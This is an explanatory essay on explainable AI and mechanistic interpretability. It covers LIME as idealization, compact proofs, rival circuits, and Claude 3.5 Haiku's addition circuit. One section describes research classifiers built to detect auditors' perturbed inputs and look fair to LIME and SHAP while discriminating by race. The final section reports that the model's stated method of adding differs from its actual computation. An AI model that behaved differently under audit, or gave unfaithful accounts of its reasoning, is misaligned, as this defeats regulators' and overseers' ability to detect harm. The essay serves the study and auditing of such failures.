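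### Rationalization or idealization

Critics say such explanations are rationalizations, like the respectable reasons people invent for decisions they made on other grounds. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models must be wrong, and that nobody should use such models for high-stakes decisions. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the explanations give only "ersatz understanding."

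Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states the objection as an argument. A stand-in does not compute the same function as the original model, and its outputs do not always match. An explanation with both faults probably does not provide significant understanding. Therefore, stand-ins do not provide significant understanding.

The loan example has both faults, since the bank multiplies while the line adds, and the two give different results for the applicant with an income of 10. Fleisher accepts that every stand-in has these faults, since one that matched the original perfectly could replace it, but he denies that they prevent understanding. The ideal gas law also gets the underlying process wrong and sometimes gives the wrong answer, yet knowing it helps people understand gases better.

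Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions have the same benefits as good idealizations in science. They simplify, since anyone can work out a linear equation with pen and paper. They show what does not matter by giving it a coefficient of zero. They also isolate one pattern from many, which is how the output changes when an input changes slightly. An applicant may well want to know that pattern, because small changes to one's finances are easier to make than large ones. Fleisher grants that inventing a simple but false model is trivial, so these benefits count in a stand-in's favour only if it also predicts well.

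Mittelstadt and colleagues had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same comparison with scientific models, because laypeople often do not know where an approximation breaks down. For example, physicists know that molecules attract each other, even though the ideal gas law sets that attraction to zero. A loan applicant who sees a zero next to "missed payments" does not know that it is an approximation, and will probably conclude that the bank ignores missed payments.

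Fleisher demands more accuracy about which inputs mattered than about how the model combined them. If a bank says it refused an applicant because their income was too low, he thinks it must be true that income drove the decision. On this point he agrees with the quasi-factivists, who require the central claims of an explanation to be true. The line in the loan example meets that standard, because income and debt did determine the score.

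Fleisher argues that we can judge a stand-in for a model nobody understands by how well it predicts, as scientists do with their models of bats and the climate, which they don't fully understand either. He admits that many current explanations lack this support. SHAP, a 2017 tool similar to LIME, uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The two tools often give different results for which features matter most.

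### Sullivan's test

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at the right kind of idealization, not that it achieves it. To check whether it does, she proposes that researchers decide what an explanation is for and which kind of idealization suits that purpose, then express that idealization as a rule that an experiment can test. They should also find out whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. For LIME, she adopts Strevens's view that an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the result, and considers three rules that could express this view.

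One rule, which she calls *map*, requires the stand-in $e$ to give the same output as the original model $b$ for every input:

$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Another, called *elimination*, concerns the features that the stand-in treats as irrelevant. Removing any set $Y$ of them from the full set of features $X$ must leave the original model's output unchanged:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

The last, *prob*, requires only that one of the other rules hold with a probability above some threshold $t$.

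To see how the rules differ, suppose the bank also takes 2 points off the score of anyone who missed more than three payments in the past year. The applicant with an income of 5 has missed none. If LIME's samples include only people with up to two missed payments, the deduction never applies, so LIME gives missed payments a coefficient of zero.

The line fails *map*, as the applicant with an income of 10 shows. But the ideal gas law would fail it too, because it gives the wrong pressure for carbon dioxide in half a litre. Requiring agreement everywhere is too strict for any explanation meant to hold only nearby, but requiring it within a stated domain could be reasonable.

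The line does better on *elimination*. If we replace the applicant's missed payments with the average among the bank's customers, say one, the score is still 2.5. If we replace them with five, the score falls to 0.5, but the decision is still a refusal. So the result depends on what "removing" a feature means, and on whether the output is the score or the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise the same difficulty about salaries, since a loan model cannot run without a salary, so we can only substitute a different one, and it is unclear which one to use.

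Another applicant has an income of 8, a debt ratio of 0.5 and five missed payments. The score is 4 − 2 = 2, so the bank refuses the loan. If LIME's samples have between four and six missed payments, the deduction applies to all of them, and missed payments again get a coefficient of zero. With no missed payments, though, this applicant would have scored 4 and got the loan. The zero, which was harmless for the applicant with an income of 5, therefore hides the reason for this refusal. *Elimination* catches the mistake if the tester replaces the five missed payments with none.

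For *prob*, we need a group of applicants, so we take 25 people with no missed payments, one for each combination of incomes 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 with debt ratios 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The line for the applicant with an income of 5 matches the bank's decision for 22 of them, or 88%. For the other three, it predicts approval but the bank refuses. If we add 25 people with the same incomes and debt ratios who have each missed five payments, the line matches the bank's decision for only 16 of them, and its overall score falls to 76%. With a threshold of 80%, the line passes for the original group and fails for the larger one, so an agreement figure means little without a description of the people it covers.

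Sullivan thinks that even 80% may be too low for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision, though *prob* could suit an engineer looking for faults across many decisions. In a 2019 comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the original model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested *elimination* directly, but she concluded that LIME and SHAP probably distort things that do make a difference, partly because researchers had fooled both.

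### Classifiers built to fool LIME

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues imagined a company that wants to sell a racist classifier. A regulator will examine the classifier with LIME or SHAP, without seeing the code, and will reject it if race turns out to affect its decisions. The company needs a classifier that discriminates against real people but looks fair to the regulator.

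Such a classifier is possible because LIME's samples do not look like real people. Adding random amounts to every number in a defendant's record might produce a 20-year-old who has spent 15 years in prison. Slack and colleagues plotted real records and altered ones together, and the two groups were clearly different. They then trained a detector to tell them apart, using a standard method that combines 100 decision trees. The finished classifier $e$ has two parts:

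$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ is an innocent one.

They tried this on three datasets. One covered 6,172 defendants in Florida whom COMPAS, a commercial program, had scored for their risk of reoffending. The others covered crime in 1,994 American communities and the credit records of 1,000 people in Germany. The biased classifiers used only race in the two American datasets and only gender in the German one. For example, $f$ labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. $\psi$ used one or two invented features uncorrelated with race in the American datasets, and the size of loan payments relative to income in the German one.

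Slack and colleagues held out a tenth of each data set for testing. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case, although the classifiers based their decisions about real people on nothing else.

LIME's explanations were accurate for the altered records. The classifier did use the innocent feature on them, so the stand-in could match its outputs there very well. But none of those records belonged to a real defendant, so the explanations held only for cases the classifier would never judge. Checking the stand-in against those same records would not have exposed this.

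Changing a real record might have revealed that the classifier uses race. If the regulator changes only a defendant's race, the new record will often still look real, and when it does, the classifier will reverse its decision. A dishonest company could train its detector on such records too, but that would be harder, because many of them would closely resemble the records of other real people.

### Explanations that people wrongly trust

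In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether experts in law and criminal justice would believe an innocent-looking explanation, which Slack and colleagues did not test. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions out of if–then rules that used race and gender. Their explanation of the model, also made of if–then rules, left out race and gender and used features that experts expect to see, such as whether the defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the misleading explanation than if they saw the model's own rules.

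The explanations in the bail experiment came from a method that produces sets of rules, although Sullivan cites the result as one about LIME. The result is still relevant to LIME, because the experts' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations they read. Misplaced trust fell in the husky experiment, where the explanation included the suspicious feature, and rose in the bail experiment, where the explanation left out race and gender.

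Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can match every one of a model's outputs and still mislead. Suppose everyone in a town's northern postcode belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the southern postcode belongs to another. If a model refuses loans based on ethnicity, an explanation that cites only postcodes will match its decision for every resident but be wrong about which input the model used. The two would give different results for someone who moved to the other postcode, just as the X-ray networks in the introduction would for a patient from a new hospital.

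The features do not have to match this perfectly. A misleading explanation exists whenever

$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

$L$ is how often the best explanation disagrees with the model. $\epsilon_R$ is how often the model disagrees with the best imitation of it that avoids the forbidden features, and $\epsilon_A$ is the accuracy lost because the explanation of that imitation must avoid them too. $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement that users will accept. If $L$ is 2%, $\epsilon_R$ is 3% and $\epsilon_A$ is 1%, the left side is 9%. Users who accept explanations that are wrong 10% of the time could then receive one that hides the model's use of race. Requiring more fidelity would rule out this explanation, but not one based on a perfect substitute for race, such as the postcodes.

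Slack and others showed in 2021 that developers can also manipulate explanations that tell people what change would have reversed a decision. Sullivan suggests combining several methods, since an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although one designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would then have to decide what to conclude when the methods disagree, and receiving several explanations at once may confuse people. Work on defences continued in 2025 with *SHLIME*, which aimed to foil the attack and used Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its point of reference.

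### Models that do not need a stand-in

Rudin recommends using a model that people can understand in the first place. The bank's original formula is an example. It has two inputs and one multiplication, so the bank could publish it, and the applicant would learn more from it than from LIME's line. Rudin argues that simple models are about as accurate as neural networks for many purposes. Fleisher agrees that where this is true, it is a strong reason to use simple models, but notes that many developers consider neural networks clearly better at tasks such as translation and image recognition.

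Language is a hard test for Rudin's proposal, because nobody has written a short formula that produces good English. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to make part of a large language model understandable by design. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs and has about eight billion weights. Like other language models, it gives every candidate for a missing word a raw score, called a logit, and favours words with high scores. But in Steerling-8B the logit for a word $y$ is exactly a sum of contributions from concepts:

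$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

$\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part the concepts don't account for. Before training, the company compiled more than 33,000 concepts with names and descriptions, such as "ranked-choice ballot counting", and used them to label over a trillion words and word fragments of text. During training, the model learned to detect these concepts and use them in choosing words. It also learned many concepts that nobody had named in advance.

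These contributions add up to a score, as they do in LIME's output, but the sum here is the last step of the model's own calculation rather than part of a stand-in. If a football concept contributes 2 to the logit for "goal", removing it at that step lowers the logit by exactly 2. The explanation is therefore faithful to the model's internal computation at that step, as well as to its outputs.

Steerling-8B also avoids the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited. Madsen and colleagues point out that deleting or replacing part of an input often produces an input unlike any in the model's training data, so the response may reveal little about how the model treats normal inputs. This problem also affects models that were not built to deceive. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so one can hide a word and measure the effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

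To measure how this design affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concepts had a small effect on how performance improved with scale, and the loss in performance did not grow as the models got larger. The part added for the concepts makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B and would be under 1% of a model as large as the leading ones. The larger models also detected the concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

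Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024, averaged 57.8%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after further training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests and five of the other models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons mix the effect of the concepts with differences in data and computing power, so the smaller models are better evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance. These models make Rudin's case stronger for language than it was in 2019, though nobody has built one at the size of the leading models.

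But Steerling-8B is less interpretable than the bank's formula, because anyone can check the whole formula, whereas the concepts explain only the model's last step. The football concept's activation depends on billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions rather than about every part of the model.

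Much of the sum also comes from unnamed concepts. By their measure, concepts account for 89% of the model's output after the final stage of training, but this includes concepts the model learned without labels. Suppose named concepts contribute 2 to a logit, unnamed ones contribute 6, and 1 is left over. The measure would be 8 out of 9, or 89%, even though a reader could name the concepts behind only 2 of the 9. Researchers can try to name the other concepts afterwards, but then they have to check whether the names are right.

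Even the concepts that had names from the start may not match those names exactly. Another language model rated how well each concept's label fit the words the concept promotes, and the average was 3.81 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The number beside "sports" would correctly predict what happens when someone removes the concept, but the label would be incomplete. An auditor looking for bias could read an exact account of the model's last step and still not notice that gender had affected the answer.

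## Measuring what simplification costs in small networks

Steerling-8B's concepts account exactly for the last step of its calculation, but not for the steps before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe those earlier steps too. They look for the procedure that an already trained network follows, much as a programmer might work out what an undocumented program does by reading and altering its code. In a small enough network, they can check their account against every possible input to measure how much accuracy each simplification loses.

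### The strict position

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. It is the computation that leads from input to output through whatever the network has learned to represent. A researcher's job is to extract that computation, and an account that reaches the right outputs by other steps is a just-so story.

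One definition of explanatory faithfulness measures how closely an explanation matches a model by comparing the explanation's values with the model's activations layer by layer. Suppose a network's values at three successive layers are 2.0, 7.1 and 3.0. An explanation that gives 2, 7 and 3 is very close. One that gives 2, −4 and 3 has the right output but the wrong value at the middle layer.

This kind of faithfulness comes in degrees, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the degree needed depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The position therefore allows some leeway in how closely an explanation matches, but not in what it has to match. Gauderis and colleagues propose that the user set a tolerance in advance, require the explanation of each component to reproduce that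 component's behaviour within that tolerance, and then look for the simplest explanation that passes.

That proposal needs a way to measure both an explanation's length and its error. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found one for a very simple task.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test every one. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

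The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, but with only one layer. A transformer moves information between positions in its input by a process called attention. Here, the network gives each of the four numbers an attention score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and adds together information from the numbers in proportion to their shares.

The researchers examined the weights and found that the attention score rises steadily with the size of the number. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share of the attention by about 3.4. The network then copies whatever it attended to into its answer. Given 21, 20, 8 and 3, it puts about 77% of its attention on 21, 23% on 20 and almost none on the others, so 21 gets the highest final score.

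The short explanation "the network attends most to the largest number and copies it" leaves out several details. For example, the order of the numbers slightly affects the attention scores. When the researchers removed that effect, average accuracy was 99.93%, so order makes almost no difference to accuracy. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in one input out of 7,000.

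### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of every calculation a network makes on one input is a formal proof of its output on that input. Together, the records for all 16.8 million inputs prove the network's exact accuracy. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs. Each of their 102 strategies is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. They proved that this bound is valid for any weights, so a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak, such as "at least 0%", but not false.

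One strategy relies on attention blending information in proportion to the shares. For the input 12, 5, 40, 9, if the network correctly answers 40 both on inputs that contain only 40, 9 and 12 and on inputs that contain only 40, 9 and 5, it must also be right on the original input. So the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. This takes about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

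The other 100 strategies go further, and many of them use the attention rule itself. The main attention scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each number that could come last in the input, and 64 columns, one for each number the network could attend to. The rows are nearly identical because the score depends almost entirely on the number attended to. A program can therefore replace the table with a single pattern shared by every row and assume the worst case for the remaining differences.

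| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy proved | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Considers only two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also reduces the attention table to one pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Also simplifies the last number's direct effect on the answer | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
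| Uses the cheapest estimate of both leftovers | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The last column gives roughly how many values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right about the network's structure. For brute force, this is 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The last four proofs have similar counts because they all calculate the copying step in full, which the researchers found no way to shorten.

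Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, but the guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network's internal steps. In some of the 151 networks, the attention table was closer to a single pattern. For those networks, strategies that relied on that pattern tended to prove higher accuracy without needing longer proofs. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

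The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. One algebraic trick raised the guarantee in the third row of the table from 34.9% to 70.2%. To illustrate the trick, suppose one quantity is $10y$ and another is $-10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is $z$, so it is never below −1. But finding the minimum of each separately gives 0 and −11, which shows only that the sum is at least −11. Moving the $-10y$ to the first quantity before taking the minimums gives the correct bound of −1. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that nobody has found a good way to use it. These networks were right 99.9% of the time even where the proof guaranteed only 28.3%.

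### Why small errors add up

Each attention score in the table comes from multiplying four matrices, which are grids of numbers derived from the weights. Each matrix consists of a clear pattern and a small remainder that looks like random noise. Gross and colleagues calculated that the four remainders together change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most about 2. Increasing a number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the remainders are too small to give 20 a higher score than 21.

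Finding that figure of 2 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. A method that needs less computation is to measure the size of each remainder separately and multiply the sizes. By one standard measure, the sizes are about 9.9, 4.4, 4.4 and 9.9. Their product is about 1,890, which allows for a difference of up to 2,670 between two scores. That difference corresponds to more than 380 steps between numbers, and there are only 63 steps from 0 to 63, so this method can't rule out that the network attends to the smallest number.

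The figure is huge because it assumes the worst at every stage. A matrix stretches some combinations of numbers more than others, and in the worst case each remainder passes on exactly the combination that the next one stretches most. Random remainders hardly ever do this. Similarly, 100 errors of +1 or −1 usually add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for 100. When remainders are multiplied, the gap between the typical case and the worst case widens at every stage.

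A better measure brought the limit down to about 47, and a more elaborate method brought it below 6 for one of the networks. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up in a neural network. The statement "the leftovers mostly cancel out" may be true and easy to grasp even if proving it requires doing the whole calculation. They suggest that researchers might have to accept guarantees that hold in typical cases instead of the worst case.

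This complicates Sullivan and Khalifa's test for idealizations, which was to put the omitted factor back and see whether anything changes. That took two extra terms for carbon dioxide, but putting the noise back into a network with billions of weights means returning to the full list of weights. Researchers can still run the network with and without the noise on a sample of inputs, but they learn only about inputs like those in the sample.

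### Proofs for other networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to a disagreement between two earlier teams, who had described different algorithms in networks that learned to combine rearrangements. Such a network is given two ways to shuffle five cards and has to identify the single shuffle that gives the same result as doing one and then the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

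Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either description. They then found a structure that both teams had overlooked, a set of points inside the network that the shuffles rearrange among themselves, just as they rearrange the cards. They built a new explanation on these points, combining elements of the earlier two descriptions. By applying it to the weights of real trained networks, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and did so three times faster than brute force. Their failure to get a guarantee from the earlier descriptions does not refute them, since a cleverer proof might exist. The new explanation may still be incomplete for the other 55%.

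People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the work. A crosscoder learns to describe a network's activations at many layers at once, as sums of features from a shared list. This is difficult because the features interact. Suppose a unit turns negative totals into zero, and one feature adds 3 to its total while another subtracts 5. Together the features produce an output of 0, but separately they produce 3 and 0, so adding their separate effects gives 3 instead of the correct 0.

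To reduce such errors, the researchers trained crosscoders to let one feature dominate at each unit. They tested this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. When they kept only the dominant feature at each unit of one layer, the description retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Simplifying further made the full description worse. The resulting proofs give useful guarantees for single layers but not yet for a whole model, even one this small.

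Two other papers aim at narrower guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automatically finding the relevant parts of a network with provable guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about extending a finding from one input to a limited neighbourhood around it, which amounts to proving a set of inputs for which an explanation holds.

### Simplifications that work only where they were fitted

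Without a proof, researchers usually check a simplified network by comparing its answers with the original's. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well those answers match on new kinds of input.

The networks were two-layer transformers trained on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 open at once. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". To predict the closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks first computed how deeply nested each bracket was, then attended to the latest one at the right depth.

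Attention compares lists of numbers, one for each position in the sequence. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists either by keeping only the few directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences, or by sorting the lists into clusters and replacing each list with the centre of its cluster. Researchers often make such simplifications to plot what a network is doing. Friedman and colleagues then ran the network with the simplified lists in place of the originals.

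On new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the version with four directions gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time. On patterns that had not appeared in training, the original was still almost perfect, but the four-direction version often gave different answers. When more than 10 brackets were open at once, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions failed in some of the cases the original handled well, such as when 11 or 12 brackets were open.

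A simplification that keeps only the features that vary most can lose important features that vary less. Suppose a network stores each bracket's depth as two numbers. The first is 10 for even depths and −10 for odd ones, and the second is a tenth of the depth. For depths from 1 to 10, the first number accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Someone who keeps only that number can tell depth 2 from depth 3 but can't tell depth 2 from depth 4. This may never cause a mistake in easy sequences. The real networks were more complicated, but Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified lists captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and missed finer ones.

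A third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the network give all its attention to the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading it. This change does not depend on any sample of data, and the simplified network closely matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns. On deeper nesting, however, it was slightly more accurate than the original, so someone who trusted it would have expected the original to succeed in cases where the original failed.

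The team also trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs. After they simplified one attention component at a time, the simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on languages not used in training. The gap was widest when the next word repeated one from earlier in the program. Simplifying a single component cut agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, perhaps because programs written by people contain other clues about which bracket comes next.

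Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to more varied data would narrow these gaps in some cases, but that a feature could still drop out if the network represents it only weakly. They simplified just one component at a time, in small models, and expect that simplifying a whole mechanism might cause larger differences.

A match on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a simplification will hold elsewhere, just as the ideal gas law's success at 24.6 litres is weak evidence that it will hold at half a litre. This matters because people often want to understand a network so that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. Anyone who proposes a simplified account should at least test it on inputs that differ from the fitting data in the ways its users will encounter. Even that is not conclusive, since the simplification that gave one bracket full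 attention passed on new patterns but failed on new depths. The compact proofs avoid the problem by covering every input, but this was possible only because Gross and colleagues could list every input in advance.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network's ur-explanation is unique, and that researchers can tell when they are close to it. They borrow an argument from philosophers, who defend scientific theories by saying that a theory's many accurate predictions would be a miracle if it were far from the truth. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of changing them, it would be a strange coincidence for the network to work some other way.

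Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such coincidences and found a great many. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test all of its parts.

Researchers tested two common ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what each of its units does. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes, and 45,543 ways of labelling their units with logical operations that fitted the activations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that carry it out. To check each candidate, they copied an internal value from a run on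 one input into a run on another and saw whether the answer changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

A hand-built network shows how two labellings can fit the same units. It has three hidden units, whose totals are $2A - B$, $2B - A$ and $A + B - 1$. Each unit's activation is its total, or zero if the total is negative. The output is half the sum of the first two activations, minus the third.

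| $A$ | $B$ | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two descriptions of the network fit every row of the table. In one, any activation above 0 counts as "on", so the first unit detects $A$, the second detects $B$, and the network returns 1 if either is on, unless both are. In the other, only activations above 1.5 count as "on" for these two units, so they detect "$A$ alone" and "$B$ alone", and the network returns 1 if either is on.

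If we run the network with $A = 1$ and $B = 0$ but change the first unit's activation from 2 to 1, the value it has when both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5. The first account predicts that the output will stay at 1 because it counts the unit as still on, while the second predicts that it will fall to 0 because it counts the unit as off. Both accounts idealize a unit with three values as a switch with two. The underlying arithmetic is not in dispute, and an account that states it correctly also predicts the output of 0.5.

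Swapping values can therefore expose an explanation that fits the activations but is wrong about how the network uses them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler case. A network copies its input to two units and returns 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit is enough to give every answer with the other removed, so "the network uses the first unit" and "the network uses the second unit" both pass a test of outputs. The two circuits are equally small, so preferring the smallest does not settle the question. Changing one unit at a time in the full network shows that both explanations are wrong. If the input is 1 and only the first unit is set to 0, the network still returns 1, which rules out the first explanation. Setting only the second unit to 0 rules out the second in the same way. The correct explanation is that either unit is sufficient.

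Méloux and colleagues, however, found that rival placements passed even the swapping test. They note that this test does not require an explanation to account for every part of the network, and they think a stricter test should make researchers justify whatever they leave out. The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit labellings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

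These are toy networks, but something similar happens in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that did the same job in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its rival circuits did not do the same job. When rivals behave differently, further tests can show that at least one is wrong. Choosing between rivals is harder when they give the same results on every test anyone has thought of.

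Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not always need to choose between explanations. An explanation is adequate if it lets an engineer predict and control a network, even if another explanation would too. Physicists have long had two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe a system in different terms and give the same predictions. Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, would also accept more than one explanation.

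Accepting several accounts is easiest when they differ in level of detail, because they can then all be true. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts with the same purpose and level of detail, so theirs do conflict, though how much depends on what each one claims. All 85 circuits are enough to produce the right answers, but they cannot all be how the network produces its answers. A test that only removes the rest of the network does not support that stronger claim for any of them.

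An explanation can meet the factive requirement without being unique, as long as researchers claim only what their tests support. An engineer deciding which units to protect from damage needs the stronger claim that the explanation is unique. In the network with two copies of its input, an engineer who had found only the first copy would expect the network to fail without it. They might switch that unit off to stop the behaviour, but nothing would change because the network could still use the second copy.

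## How Claude adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Gross and colleagues could test their account of a small network on every possible input, but nobody can do that for a language model that accepts any text. Researchers can still trace how a language model performs a narrow task, then change something inside the model to test their account. They can also ask the model how it got its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did both with an addition problem, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

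### Two paths to 95

The researchers gave the model the text "calc: 36+59=", and it continued with 95. To find out how it got the answer, they looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that usually accompany something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6. They found two paths working in parallel.

One path estimated the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature that the researchers labelled "the sum is near 92". The other path worked out only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for that combination, and then to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths favoured 95.

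The estimate can be rough. Suppose the model chose the number ending in 5 closest to its estimate. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would then give 95, while an estimate of 89 would give 85.

The feature for "6 and 9" is like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explain why the model needs such entries. A feature switches on when its total is above zero, and the total here is a contribution $p$ from the first number plus a contribution $q$ from the second. Suppose a single feature could detect every pair that adds up to 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both be positive. But rearranging those totals gives

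$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. So the model cannot go from the two numbers to their sum in one step, and it uses intermediate features for particular combinations.

The same "6 and 9" feature was active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

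### The method that Claude described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to give the sum in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens" to get 95.

This is a good explanation of why 95 is correct. The school method works because

$$36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95$$

and carrying the 1 moves ten of the fifteen into the tens column. A pupil who understands this can add any two numbers. But why 95 is correct and why Claude answered 95 are different questions, just as cloudy lungs can be a sign of infection without being the reason for a program's score. The reply gives the right output and refers to the right digits, but it is wrong about the model's internal steps.

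The best evidence that the model doesn't carry the 1 comes from interventions. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the ones column because the 1 is carried from there. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the last digits, which disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. If the model were carrying, that estimate should have been disrupted too. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

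The wrong answers that these interventions produced are weaker evidence of how the model adds. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place, but a pupil who misread 36 as 39 and carried the 1 would also get 98. Suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, although the same pattern, adding 6 to 6, would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such numbers.

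Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums by whatever method worked. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. Claude's reply therefore differs from the ideal gas law or a teacher's simplification, because nobody who knew how Claude adds chose the carrying explanation for its usefulness.

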